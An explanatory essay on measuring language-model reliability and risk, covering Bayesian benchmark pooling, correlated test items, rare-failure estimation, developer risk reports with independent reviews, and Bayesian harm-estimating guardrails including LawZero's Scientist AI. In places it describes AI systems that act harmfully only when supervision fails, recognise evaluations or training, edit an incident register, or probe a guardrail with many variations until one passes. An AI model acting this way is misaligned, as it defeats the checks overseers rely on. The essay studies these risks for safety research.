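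Each subdomain has its own success rate θ. Within a domain, these rates come from a shared Beta distribution with mean μ and strength ν, where ν counts like a number of earlier observations. For fixed μ and ν, a subdomain with C successes in N tests has the posterior mean

(C + μν)/(N + ν).

If μ = 0.9 and ν = 50, a subdomain with 6 successes in 10 tests gets an estimate of 85%, because its own data count for little. With 600 successes in 1,000 tests, the estimate is 61%. HIP-LLM gives μ a Beta(a, b) prior and ν a Gamma(c, d) prior, whose mean is c/d, and updates both with the results from every subdomain in the domain. It then averages the subdomain rates with weights from the operational profile to get a rate for the domain, and averages the domains in the same way. HIP-LLM treats domains as independent, so a failure at coding doesn't change the estimate for reading.

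The method also allows a range for each of a, b, c and d. It computes a posterior for many combinations of values within those ranges and reports the highest and lowest curves. This applies the set-of-priors approach from imprecise probability at the top of the hierarchy.

Translating a belief into such ranges is easy to get wrong. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues suggest ranges of 8 to 18 for a and 2 to 4 for b for an assessor who expects a success rate between 80% and 90%. The priors with a = 8, b = 2 and a = 18, b = 2 have means of 80% and 90%. But the ranges also allow a = 8 with b = 4, whose mean is 67%, so the set includes priors that the assessor would reject.

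In the main experiment, four models took two coding benchmarks and the two reading tests, with a fresh session for each task. Under the dataset-size weights, the expected success rate on the next task was between about 80% and 87%. The chance of completing every task in a run fell quickly as the run got longer. A model with a known success rate of 87% completes ten independent tasks in a row 25% of the time.

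The ranking of the models is less trustworthy because the paper gives two incompatible versions. In the accuracy table, Claude Haiku 3.5 has the highest score on RACE-H (86%) and GPT-4o the lowest, but in the paper's description of the posterior curves, Haiku ranks last and GPT-4o second.

A simulation with known success rates allows a fairer check. It had four subdomains, each with between 100 and 1,000 tests, and a true overall success rate of 58.6%. The table shows the results when every method used the correct operational profile. HiBayES, an earlier hierarchical method from 2025, also pools related subdomains but uses a single, deliberately uninformative prior.

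| Method | Median estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Separate Beta-binomial models, uniform priors | 57.8% | 54.9% to 60.6% |
| HiBayES | 57.5% | 54.6% to 60.1% |
| HIP-LLM | 57.4% to 58.2% | 54.5% to 61.0% |

All three intervals contain the true value, and the simplest method does about as well as the others. Pooling made HiBayES slightly less accurate here, and using a set of priors widened the interval by less than one percentage point. With ten times as many tests, the methods' intervals were almost identical. However, HIP-LLM's reported medians in that run are hard to accept because they lie outside its own 90% intervals under two of the three profiles.

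The simulation also used incorrect weights, based on dataset sizes. With the smaller samples, these raised the separate models' error from 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points. With the larger samples, they gave a smaller error than the correct weights, 0.5 points against 0.7, because both sets of weights produced nearly the same average in this example. GPT-4o's reading scores are better evidence of how much error a wrong profile can cause.

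The simulated model failed about 41% of the time, so the comparison didn't cover models that almost never fail, for which the choice of prior matters most.

The result also depends on what counts as success. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 47.1% of 257 Python exercises when it had one attempt at each, and 49.4% when one correct answer in three attempts was enough. The difference is small here, but the single-attempt rate is the one that applies to a user who sees only the first answer.

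### Prompts made from the same template

HIP-LLM assumes that tasks within a subdomain are independent, which excludes agents whose later tasks depend on earlier ones. To test this assumption, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues asked a model 300 BoolQ questions in one continuous session, so its conversation history kept growing. They represented the effect by raising the BoolQ success rate from 91.5% to as much as 94.5%. This adjustment shifts the estimate but doesn't account for the fact that each result provides less evidence when results are correlated.

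Test sets often contain correlated items because their makers write a few templates and fill them in with different names, places or numbers. If a model mishandles a template, it may fail on many of the prompts made from it. Let each template produce m prompts, and let ρ be the correlation between the results of two prompts from the same template. The variance of the average result is then larger than for independent prompts by a factor of

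1 + (m − 1)ρ.

If a test uses m prompts from each template, and results within a template have correlation ρ, the variance of the measured failure rate is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be with independent prompts. The 1 comes from each prompt's own variance, and the rest from its correlation with the m − 1 others from its template. With 3,000 prompts from 100 templates, m is 30. If ρ = 0.5, the factor is 15.5, so the 3,000 prompts give about as much information as 194 independent ones. If the model passes every prompt, allowing for this correlation raises the rough 95% upper bound on the failure rate from 0.1% to about 1.5%, and the expected number of failures in a million uses from 333 to about 5,100.

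Adding new templates works much better than writing more prompts from the same templates, which hardly helps. With 30,000 prompts from the same templates, the effective number of prompts is 199, and it can never exceed 200.

The 1.5% is rough because the factor describes variance, and two sets of templates with the same correlation can have different chances of a clean run. Suppose each template is either sound or broken, and a broken one fails half of its prompts. When few are broken, the correlation is about 0.5. Thirty prompts would almost certainly expose a broken template, so a clean run amounts to observing 100 sound templates, and the bound is about 1.5%. If the templates' failure rates instead follow a Beta distribution with the same correlation (ν = 1 in the hierarchical model), many templates have very low but non-zero rates, and the bound is about 0.75%.

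A developer also can't estimate ρ from a clean run, because the results don't vary if every prompt succeeds. The developer has to assume a value or borrow one from a test with more failures. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) addresses this kind of doubt by extending conservative Bayesian inference and deriving the worst-case priors when test results may be correlated.

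Evaluators of language models have begun to report this uncertainty. In a 2024 report described by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, Miller at Anthropic recommends publishing error bars with benchmark scores, widening them when questions are related, and comparing two models question by question. Suppose two models score 80% and 82% on the same 1,000 questions. If we treat the scores as independent, the two-point difference has a standard error of 1.75 points. If the models tend to fail on the same questions, with a correlation of 0.7, the standard error is only 0.96 points, which makes the difference much more convincing.

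Miller's method corrects the error bars for clustering, whereas HiBayES models the groups and estimates a rate for each. Neither specifies an operational profile, so their error bars apply to deployment only if the benchmark happens to resemble actual use.

### Failures too rare to sample

To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below one in a million, a developer would need about three million independent tests without a failure. Some failures matter at even lower rates. *Probabilistic Methods*, part of a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives the example of an AI system that tries to subvert human supervision and acts harmfully only in the very rare cases where supervision will predictably fail. A test set of ordinary size would almost certainly contain none of these cases.

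The agenda builds on low-probability estimation, a problem posed by Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton. The goal is to estimate the probability that a given model produces some output, using an exact description of how its inputs are generated, when that probability is too small to estimate by random sampling. Wu and Hilton compared two approaches on small language models.

One approach, importance sampling, is to oversample inputs that are likely to cause the failure and then correct for the oversampling. Suppose a model fails exactly when three unusual features occur together, and each occurs independently in 1% of inputs. The failure rate is one in a million, so a test of 10,000 random inputs has a 99% chance of finding no failures. If we instead generate inputs in which each feature occurs half of the time, about 1,250 of 10,000 will fail. Each failing input is (0.5/0.01)³, or 125,000, times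 as common in this test as in real use, so we count it as 1/125,000 of a failure. The total is about 0.01 failures in 10,000 inputs, or one in a million, with a standard error of under 3% of that estimate.

This works because we knew which features to make common. In a real network, we would have to search for them. If the search misses a second trigger, the estimate leaves it out, and the small standard error doesn't reflect the omission.

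The other approach, activation extrapolation, fits a probability distribution to a model's internal values on ordinary inputs and calculates how often they would reach the level that produces the failure. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer when the safe answer's logit minus the harmful answer's logit is below zero, and that this difference averages 8 with a standard deviation of 2. The difference would fall below zero in about 3 cases in 100,000 under a Gaussian distribution, but in about 70 in 100,000 under a logistic distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, because the logistic has heavier tails. The estimate therefore depends on the shape of the distribution in a region where there may be no observations.

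Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling gave better estimates than activation extrapolation, and that both did better than random sampling. Their setting was favourable because the input distribution was fully specified. A deployed model's input distribution is its operational profile, which developers know only approximately. A rough profile may be accurate enough for common tasks and still misjudge the frequency of a rare combination of features by a factor of a thousand.

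Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic proposed a different kind of extrapolation in 2025. A language model generates its output at random, so a query that looks safe in one test may still have a small probability of producing a harmful answer. The researchers estimate that probability for each query in a test set and study how the largest one grows with the number of queries. As a simplified example, suppose the largest probability is typically 10^−8 among 100 queries and 10^−7 among 1,000. If each tenfold increase in queries keeps raising it tenfold, it will reach 10^−4 among a million. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample, gives conditions under which the highest probabilities follow a regular pattern that a fitted curve can extend to larger numbers of queries.

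"Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" tests forecasts of behaviours including help with dangerous chemical synthesis and power-seeking actions, for up to a thousand times as many queries as were used to make the forecasts. The method uses information from near misses, which the Beta-binomial model counts simply as successes. But it assumes that the larger set of queries comes from the same distribution, so it can't account for a new kind of query that appears only after release.

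### A claim with no sampling model

None of these methods applies directly if a model behaves differently when it detects a test, because its test results are then not a sample of its behaviour in use. Developers still have to judge whether a model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims they didn't intend, and how much harm it could do.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, gives this judgement in words instead of calculated rates. The report says it is "very unlikely" that the models it covers have severe and pervasive misalignment that the company hasn't noticed. It bases this on experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to cause misalignment, how the covered models were trained, and an alignment assessment that looks for bad behaviour. It also acknowledges that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

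Under Bayes' rule, how much a clean assessment lowers the probability of hidden misalignment depends on how likely the assessment was to detect it. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 10% chance of hidden misalignment, and the assessment finds nothing. If it would have detected misalignment 90% of the time, the probability falls to 1.1%. If it would have detected it only half of the time, the probability falls to 5.3%. If the model can hide its aims throughout the assessment, the probability stays at 10%, and repeating the assessment won't lower it.

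The detection rate is hard to measure because nobody has a collection of naturally misaligned models with known aims. Developers can train misaligned models on purpose, but an assessment that catches those might miss one whose misalignment arose in another way.

In March, the independent evaluator METR reviewed Anthropic's earlier report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) disagreed with the company mainly about how sensitive its alignment assessment was, since some mild misbehaviour had gone unnoticed. METR also relied partly on the model's weeks of public use without a major incident. Such a record is good evidence against frequent, visible harm, but much weaker evidence against harm that would occur only in rare circumstances or that nobody would notice.

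In METR's October review of the August report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

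The review was fairly brief and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but Jurkovic and colleagues state that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they didn't change their conclusions. They agreed mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. That reason will be weaker for more capable models.

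## Can a Bayesian estimate of harm guard an AI agent's actions?

An AI agent with a low failure rate over a year can still cause serious harm with a single action, such as deleting a company's only copy of its records. A guardrail is a separate program that checks each action before the agent takes it. It estimates the probability that the action will cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate is above a threshold.

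The usual Bayesian estimate of harm averages over all hypotheses, so it can be low even if one unlikely hypothesis predicts disaster. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more cautious estimate. Its guardrail keeps a posterior over hypotheses about how the world works, looks for a plausible one that predicts a lot of harm, and judges the agent's action by that hypothesis.

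### Three theories about a backup

Suppose an agent is about to delete a folder of old files. Every file has a backup under theory A, only some do under theory B, and none do under theory C. Before deciding, the system checks logs from the backup software. A log is clean with probability 90% under A, 70% under B and 50% under C. The first three logs are clean.

| Theory | Prior | Posterior | Harm if the agent deletes | Posterior × harm |
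|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 79.1% | 1% | 0.008 |
| B | 30% | 18.6% | 20% | 0.037 |
| C | 10% | 2.3% | 90% | 0.020 |

The average probability of harm is 6.5%, so a guardrail that compares the average with a 10% threshold allows the deletion. If C is true, the probability of harm is 90%.

The simpler of the two rules that Bengio and colleagues study picks the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and probability of harm, then uses that theory's probability of harm as the estimate. Here that theory is B, so the estimate is 20% and the guardrail blocks the deletion. They prove that if observations are i.i.d. and the true theory is on a finite or countable list and has a prior above zero, then from some point on the estimate is never below the true probability of harm.

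In the proof, let P(X) be the posterior probability of theory X and h(X) the harm it predicts. The rule selects the theory S that maximizes P(X)h(X), so P(S)h(S) ≥ P(T)h(T), where T is the true theory. With i.i.d. data, P(T) tends to 1, so eventually T is more probable than any other theory and P(T) ≥ P(S). Therefore P(T)h(S) ≥ P(S)h(S) ≥ P(T)h(T), and dividing by P(T) gives h(S) ≥ h(T).

The theorem doesn't specify how many observations are needed to reach that point, because the number depends on which theory is true and on luck, so nobody knows when it has come. In the example, A is the most probable theory, but if C is true, the estimate of 20% is far too low. With enough data, the plain average also converges to the true risk.

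The rule can be less cautious than the posterior-weighted average of the theories' predictions. Suppose one theory has a posterior of 50% and predicts harm with probability 10%, while ten others each have a posterior of 5% and predict harm with probability 90%. The first theory has the largest product of posterior and harm probability (0.05, compared with 0.045 for each of the others), so the rule's estimate is 10%, but the average is 50%.

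### When the agent's actions affect the data

An agent's observations are rarely i.i.d., because its actions affect what it sees next. Bengio and colleagues therefore prove a second bound that allows any dependence between observations. It relies on how far the posterior probability of the truth can fall.

Suppose C is true. Its prior probability is 10%, so its inverse is 10. Averaged over the three theories, the first log has an 80% chance of being clean. A clean log lowers C's probability to 0.05/0.80, or 6.25%, and raises the inverse to 16. A faulty log raises C's probability to 0.05/0.20, or 25%, and lowers the inverse to 4. Under C both results are equally likely, so the expected inverse is (16 + 4)/2 = 10, the same as before.

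This works for any set of theories. An observation z multiplies the inverse by M(z)/T(z), where T(z) is the probability of z under the truth and M(z) is its average probability over all the theories. The expected multiplier is the sum of T(z) × M(z)/T(z), or simply M(z), over the observations possible under the truth, so it can't exceed 1. The inverse is therefore a supermartingale, a quantity that never rises on average.

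Jean Ville proved in 1939 that a non-negative supermartingale that starts at 10 has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 100. So if C is true, its posterior has at most a 10% chance of ever falling to 1%, however many logs the system reads. In general, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true hypothesis never falls below δ times its prior.

The guardrail uses this fact to build a set of credible theories. It ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and the theories ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the set contains the true theory at every step. The highest harm that any theory in the set predicts is then at least the true harm.

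For δ = 10% and a true theory with a 10% prior, α must be below 0.01. The rules give these estimates after the three clean logs.

| Rule | Estimated probability of harm |
|---|---|
| Average over all theories | 6.5% |
| Largest product | 20% |
| Credible set, α = 0.05 | 20% |
| Credible set, α = 0.009 | 90% |

Two more clean logs would lower C's posterior to 0.8% and drop it from the set even with α = 0.009. If C is true, five clean logs in a row happen 3% of the time, which is within the 10% that the theorem allows. Bengio and colleagues also give a looser bound that needs no set of theories. It divides the largest product by δ times the prior of the truth. Here that bound is 372%, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 100%.

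The safer setting causes a delay when the deletion is harmless. If A is true, it takes about eight typical logs to remove C from the set and about 35 to remove B, and the estimate falls to 1% only after both are removed.

Choosing α also requires a guess about the true theory's prior, because nobody knows which theory is true. If that prior might be one in a million and δ is 1%, α must be below 10^−8. If the leading theory has a probability of 50%, the set could then contain up to about 69 million theories. If the true theory is missing from the list, its prior is zero and no α is small enough.

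### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tried both rules on a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of ten arms. Each arm has ten yes-or-no features that the agent can see. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features add to the reward. An arm's average reward is the number of such features it has, and each reward includes Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. There are 1,024 possible lists, all equally likely at the start, and the agent updates their probabilities after each reward. The agent chooses at random, but is more likely to choose arms with a higher expected reward.

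If a reward exceeds a limit, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The limit is close to the average reward expected from the best arm, so the arms with the highest average rewards are also the most dangerous. An arm whose average equals the limit sets off an explosion half of the time, and one whose average is two units lower does so 2.3% of the time.

The researchers ran 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps each. An episode also ended if the guardrail rejected every arm. They compared four guardrails at several thresholds, including one that "cheats" by using the true list.

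| Guardrail | What happened |
|---|---|
| True list | Almost no deaths at strict thresholds, many at a threshold of 10% |
| Average over all lists | No deaths at strict thresholds, frequent deaths at looser ones, and generally less reward than with the true list |
| Largest product | Very cautious, like a credible set with a low α |
| Credible set, α near 0 | Rejected almost every arm, so few deaths and little reward |
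| Credible set, α near 1 | Rarely rejected an arm, so frequent deaths |

Raising α increased the reward up to a point, but at the 10% threshold the reward then fell because so many episodes ended early. With middling values of α, the credible set did about as well as the average, sometimes with more deaths and less reward and sometimes the reverse. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that the cautious rule balances safety and reward better than the average does, although adjusting α does give the engineer a reliable way to trade reward for safety.

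Even the true list allowed many deaths at the 10% threshold because the risks add up over many actions. If every action carries a 10% risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 steps is 93%, and at 1% per action it is still 22%. The risk limit for each action therefore has to depend on how many actions the agent will perform.

In a separate test, the agent chose arms at random, with no blocking and no explosions, and the researchers compared the credible set's estimates with the true risks. With 1,024 equally likely lists, a 90% guarantee requires α to be below about 0.0001. For much larger values, the estimates were still too high far more often than the theorem promises, but mostly for less dangerous actions, where overestimates matter less. For actions with a true risk of 50%, a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low.

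The setting is also much easier than a real one. The prior contains the truth, a computer can check all 1,024 lists exactly, a formula defines harm, and the harm is immediate. The agent also doesn't try to get dangerous actions past the guardrail.

### From the theorem to a working guardrail

The first remaining problem Bengio and colleagues list is excess caution. Suppose we add a theory D to the backup example, under which every file has a backup but nobody can restore it. D makes the same predictions about the logs as A, but predicts harm with probability 90%. If D's prior is one thirtieth of A's, its posterior stays at one thirtieth of A's however many logs we collect, and settles at about 3% if A is true. With α = 0.009, the guardrail would block the deletion forever, even though the average risk would settle at 3.9%. Restoring one file would distinguish D from A, which more logs can't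 do. The paper suggests learning from a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour, much as Plaut's agents ask a person about unfamiliar situations.

Computing the posterior is hard when there are too many theories to list. The paper's main suggestion is amortised inference, training a network to output the required probabilities directly so that most of the computation happens before the agent acts. The network can miss a plausible theory altogether, and its training won't reveal the omission if it checks only the theories the network itself proposes.

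The guardrail must also find the cautious theory before the agent acts. A network could propose theories at random, favouring those with a large product of posterior and harm, but failing to find a dangerous theory does not prove that none exists. The search is harder for the credible set than for the average, because a single rare theory can determine the whole estimate.

A complete theory of the world is too large to handle, and people manage with partial ones. For example, knowing that the backup server may have been offline since March is a good reason to wait, and it requires no theory of the rest of the company. Bounds that work with partial theories would make the search easier and might remove the need for a prior that includes a complete and correct model. Bengio and colleagues leave developing such bounds to future work.

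Estimating harm also requires defining it. A rule such as "do not destroy important data" has several reasonable readings, and labelling enough examples by hand is impractical. The proposal is to treat the readings as further hypotheses and assign them probabilities, so that an action gets a high harm estimate if it is harmful under a plausible reading.

Data about harm can also be wrong. Suppose the system learns about harm from an incident register. One theory predicts actual harm, and another predicts what the register will contain. While the register is accurate, the two make identical predictions, so the ratio of their probabilities stays fixed. With a small enough α, both will probably stay in the credible set until an agent first tries to edit the register. If the edit itself counts as harm under the right theory, the guardrail can block it. This protection depends on blocking the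 first attempt, because a successful edit produces data that favour the wrong theory.

An agent may also learn where the estimator is wrong. Suppose the estimator passes one harmful action in 1,000 by mistake. An agent that proposes a single harmful action will almost certainly fail, but one that tries 1,000 independent variations has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Training that rewards an agent for getting its actions approved would push it to find the variations that pass. The theorems assume exact probabilities, so they don't cover an agent that exploits the estimator's errors.

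### Is the Bayesian part doing the work?

A Bayesian network can learn the same spurious correlations as an ordinary one. If the prior gives the brightness rule 90%, averaging over the rules gives only a 14% chance that calling a sunny American tank "Soviet" is a mistake. The credible set partly solves this problem. With α = 0.05 it contains both rules, and the guardrail blocks the answer because the type rule gives a 95% chance of a mistake. The right rule needs only enough weight to stay in the set, but an approximate posterior may give it none. Even with careful sampling, a Bayesian network can be less reliable than an ordinary one, as Izmailov and colleagues found with pixelated photographs.

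An ordinary ensemble may be good enough, since it already compares several networks that fit the data. But a small random ensemble can miss rare theories. Even with exact samples from the posterior, it would take about 130 networks to have a 95% chance of including theory C, which has a probability of 2.3%. A Bayesian method that could search for C directly would be an improvement, but that search is still an unsolved problem. And a guardrail that responds to every theory with a probability of around 2% will also respond to many like D, so finding more of them may only make it block more actions.

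A good prior over harm is at least as hard to write as a good prior over facts. If the list of possible meanings of "harm" is long enough, almost any action will count as harmful under at least one of them, but a short list may leave out the right meaning. Learning the meanings from human writing helps with ordinary cases, where people's views are on record. It helps less with actions whose effects people can't follow, where a guardrail would be most valuable, because the writing doesn't distinguish actions that are harmful from actions a person would call harmful.

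Calibrated uncertainty also doesn't make a system safe. A thief who can accurately estimate the chance of getting caught is better at stealing. One reply is that the guardrail doesn't need the agent to have good aims, because a separate estimator does the blocking. That leaves open whether the estimator has aims of its own.

When forecasts affect what happens, good calibration can't settle whether an estimate of harm can guard an agent's actions. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a number moves up or down by one at each step. If the published probability of an upward step is anywhere between 25% and 75%, it becomes the true probability. Every forecast in that range is therefore perfectly calibrated, and a forecaster could push the number towards a target by choosing among them.

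### Scientist AI

The 2026 paper sets out the safety argument for Scientist AI, a design for a system that predicts events without trying to influence them. The design comes from LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. In July 2026, *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reported that LawZero had about 40 staff and hadn't decided on a final product. Its immediate goal was a guardrail that attaches to existing models. In September, LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany. The money will pay for more researchers, computing in Canada and an office in Berlin, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*.

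The design centres on the Predictor, a network that learns to approximate the posterior probability of statements in ordinary language. Before training, a process called contextualisation rewrites most text as a record of who said what. For example, the line "all files have backups" in a memo becomes "the IT manager wrote on 3 May that all files have backups". The Predictor treats "all files have backups" as a separate, unobserved statement and has to estimate its probability. The aim is for the Predictor to explain what people write instead of imitating it. The paper lists what contextualisation must achieve but doesn't provide a finished algorithm.

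The other main requirement is that training must be "consequence-invariant". The Predictor learns from a fixed dataset, and developers never reward it, or choose between versions of it, because of what happened after someone used its answers. In the example of the moving number, a Predictor that fully met the formal condition would have to treat the two directions alike, so it would give an upward step at 3 the same probability as a downward step at −3. It could still push the number towards 0, but it couldn't push it towards 5 from every starting point. Bengio and colleagues require this symmetry only of the training process, because a partly trained Predictor will make lopsided errors. They admit that the symmetry is hard to verify from outside.

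Their main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would raise the risk of a specified harm too far even with the guardrail in place. It sorts Predictors into bands by training loss, which measures how far each one is from the exact posterior. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the weights are random, and let K be the most by which training can multiply that share. Then at every stage of training

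probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ K × R.

If R were one in a million and K were 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000. The argument depends on whether K and R are actually small.

The argument for a small R is that serious harm would take many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that must wrongly approve 100 replies to each of 100 users before severe harm results. If one Predictor in 100 made each error and the errors were independent, only a fraction of 10^−20,000 would make all 10,000. This figure is an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. The errors are unlikely to be independent, because one network makes all 10,000 judgements. If one Predictor in 1,000 consistently failed to recognise slow manipulation, R could be close to one in 1,000.

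The argument for a small K is that training contains no signal that favours dangerous Predictors. But training could favour them by accident, for example if the simplest way to fit the data also creates the blind spot. Neither K nor R can be computed directly. Researchers can search a band for dangerous Predictors. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not confirm it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the chance of a dangerous system extremely small, but that description is fair only if one accepts the paper's stated conditions.

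The Predictor might also represent something that its answers don't reveal. AI safety researchers call extracting this information "eliciting latent knowledge". Scientist AI has a second component, the Explainer, which proposes statements in ordinary language that are relevant to a question. The Predictor assigns them probabilities and uses them in its answer, so people can inspect the reasoning. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out anything the network represents but can't put into words.

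LawZero has also published experiments on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers switched off some of a model's internal values, or added noise to them, while it read one sentence, then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. The models easily identified it, often with perfect accuracy. Some training methods disturb a network in the same way, so a model might be able to recognise that it is in training. This matters for any safety argument that relies on a model behaving the same way in training and in use, although the experiments didn't test Scientist AI itself.

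Unlike the guardrail in the 2024 paper, the one in the 2026 design uses the Predictor's estimate of the posterior average, with a cautious threshold, instead of searching for the most worrying credible theory. It compares the log odds of harm if the system gives an answer with the log odds if it stays silent. A rise in the probability of harm from 1% to 2% adds 0.70 to the log odds, while a rise from 50% to 51% adds only 0.04. The comparison assumes that silence is the safe choice, which would be wrong for a system landing an aircraft.

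Small increases can accumulate here too. If 50 answers each raise the log odds by 0.1, and the effects add up, a risk of 0.1% becomes 13%. Bengio and colleagues must therefore also assume that, even with the exact posterior, the guardrail keeps the total risk within limits over the whole period of use. They suggest giving the system a risk budget to divide among its answers, but leave the details open.

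The theorem also measures danger by the posterior rather than by what happens. If the backups are faulty but the data contain no sign of it, an honest Predictor will give the deletion a low probability of harm, the guardrail will allow it, and the guarantee will not cover the resulting loss.
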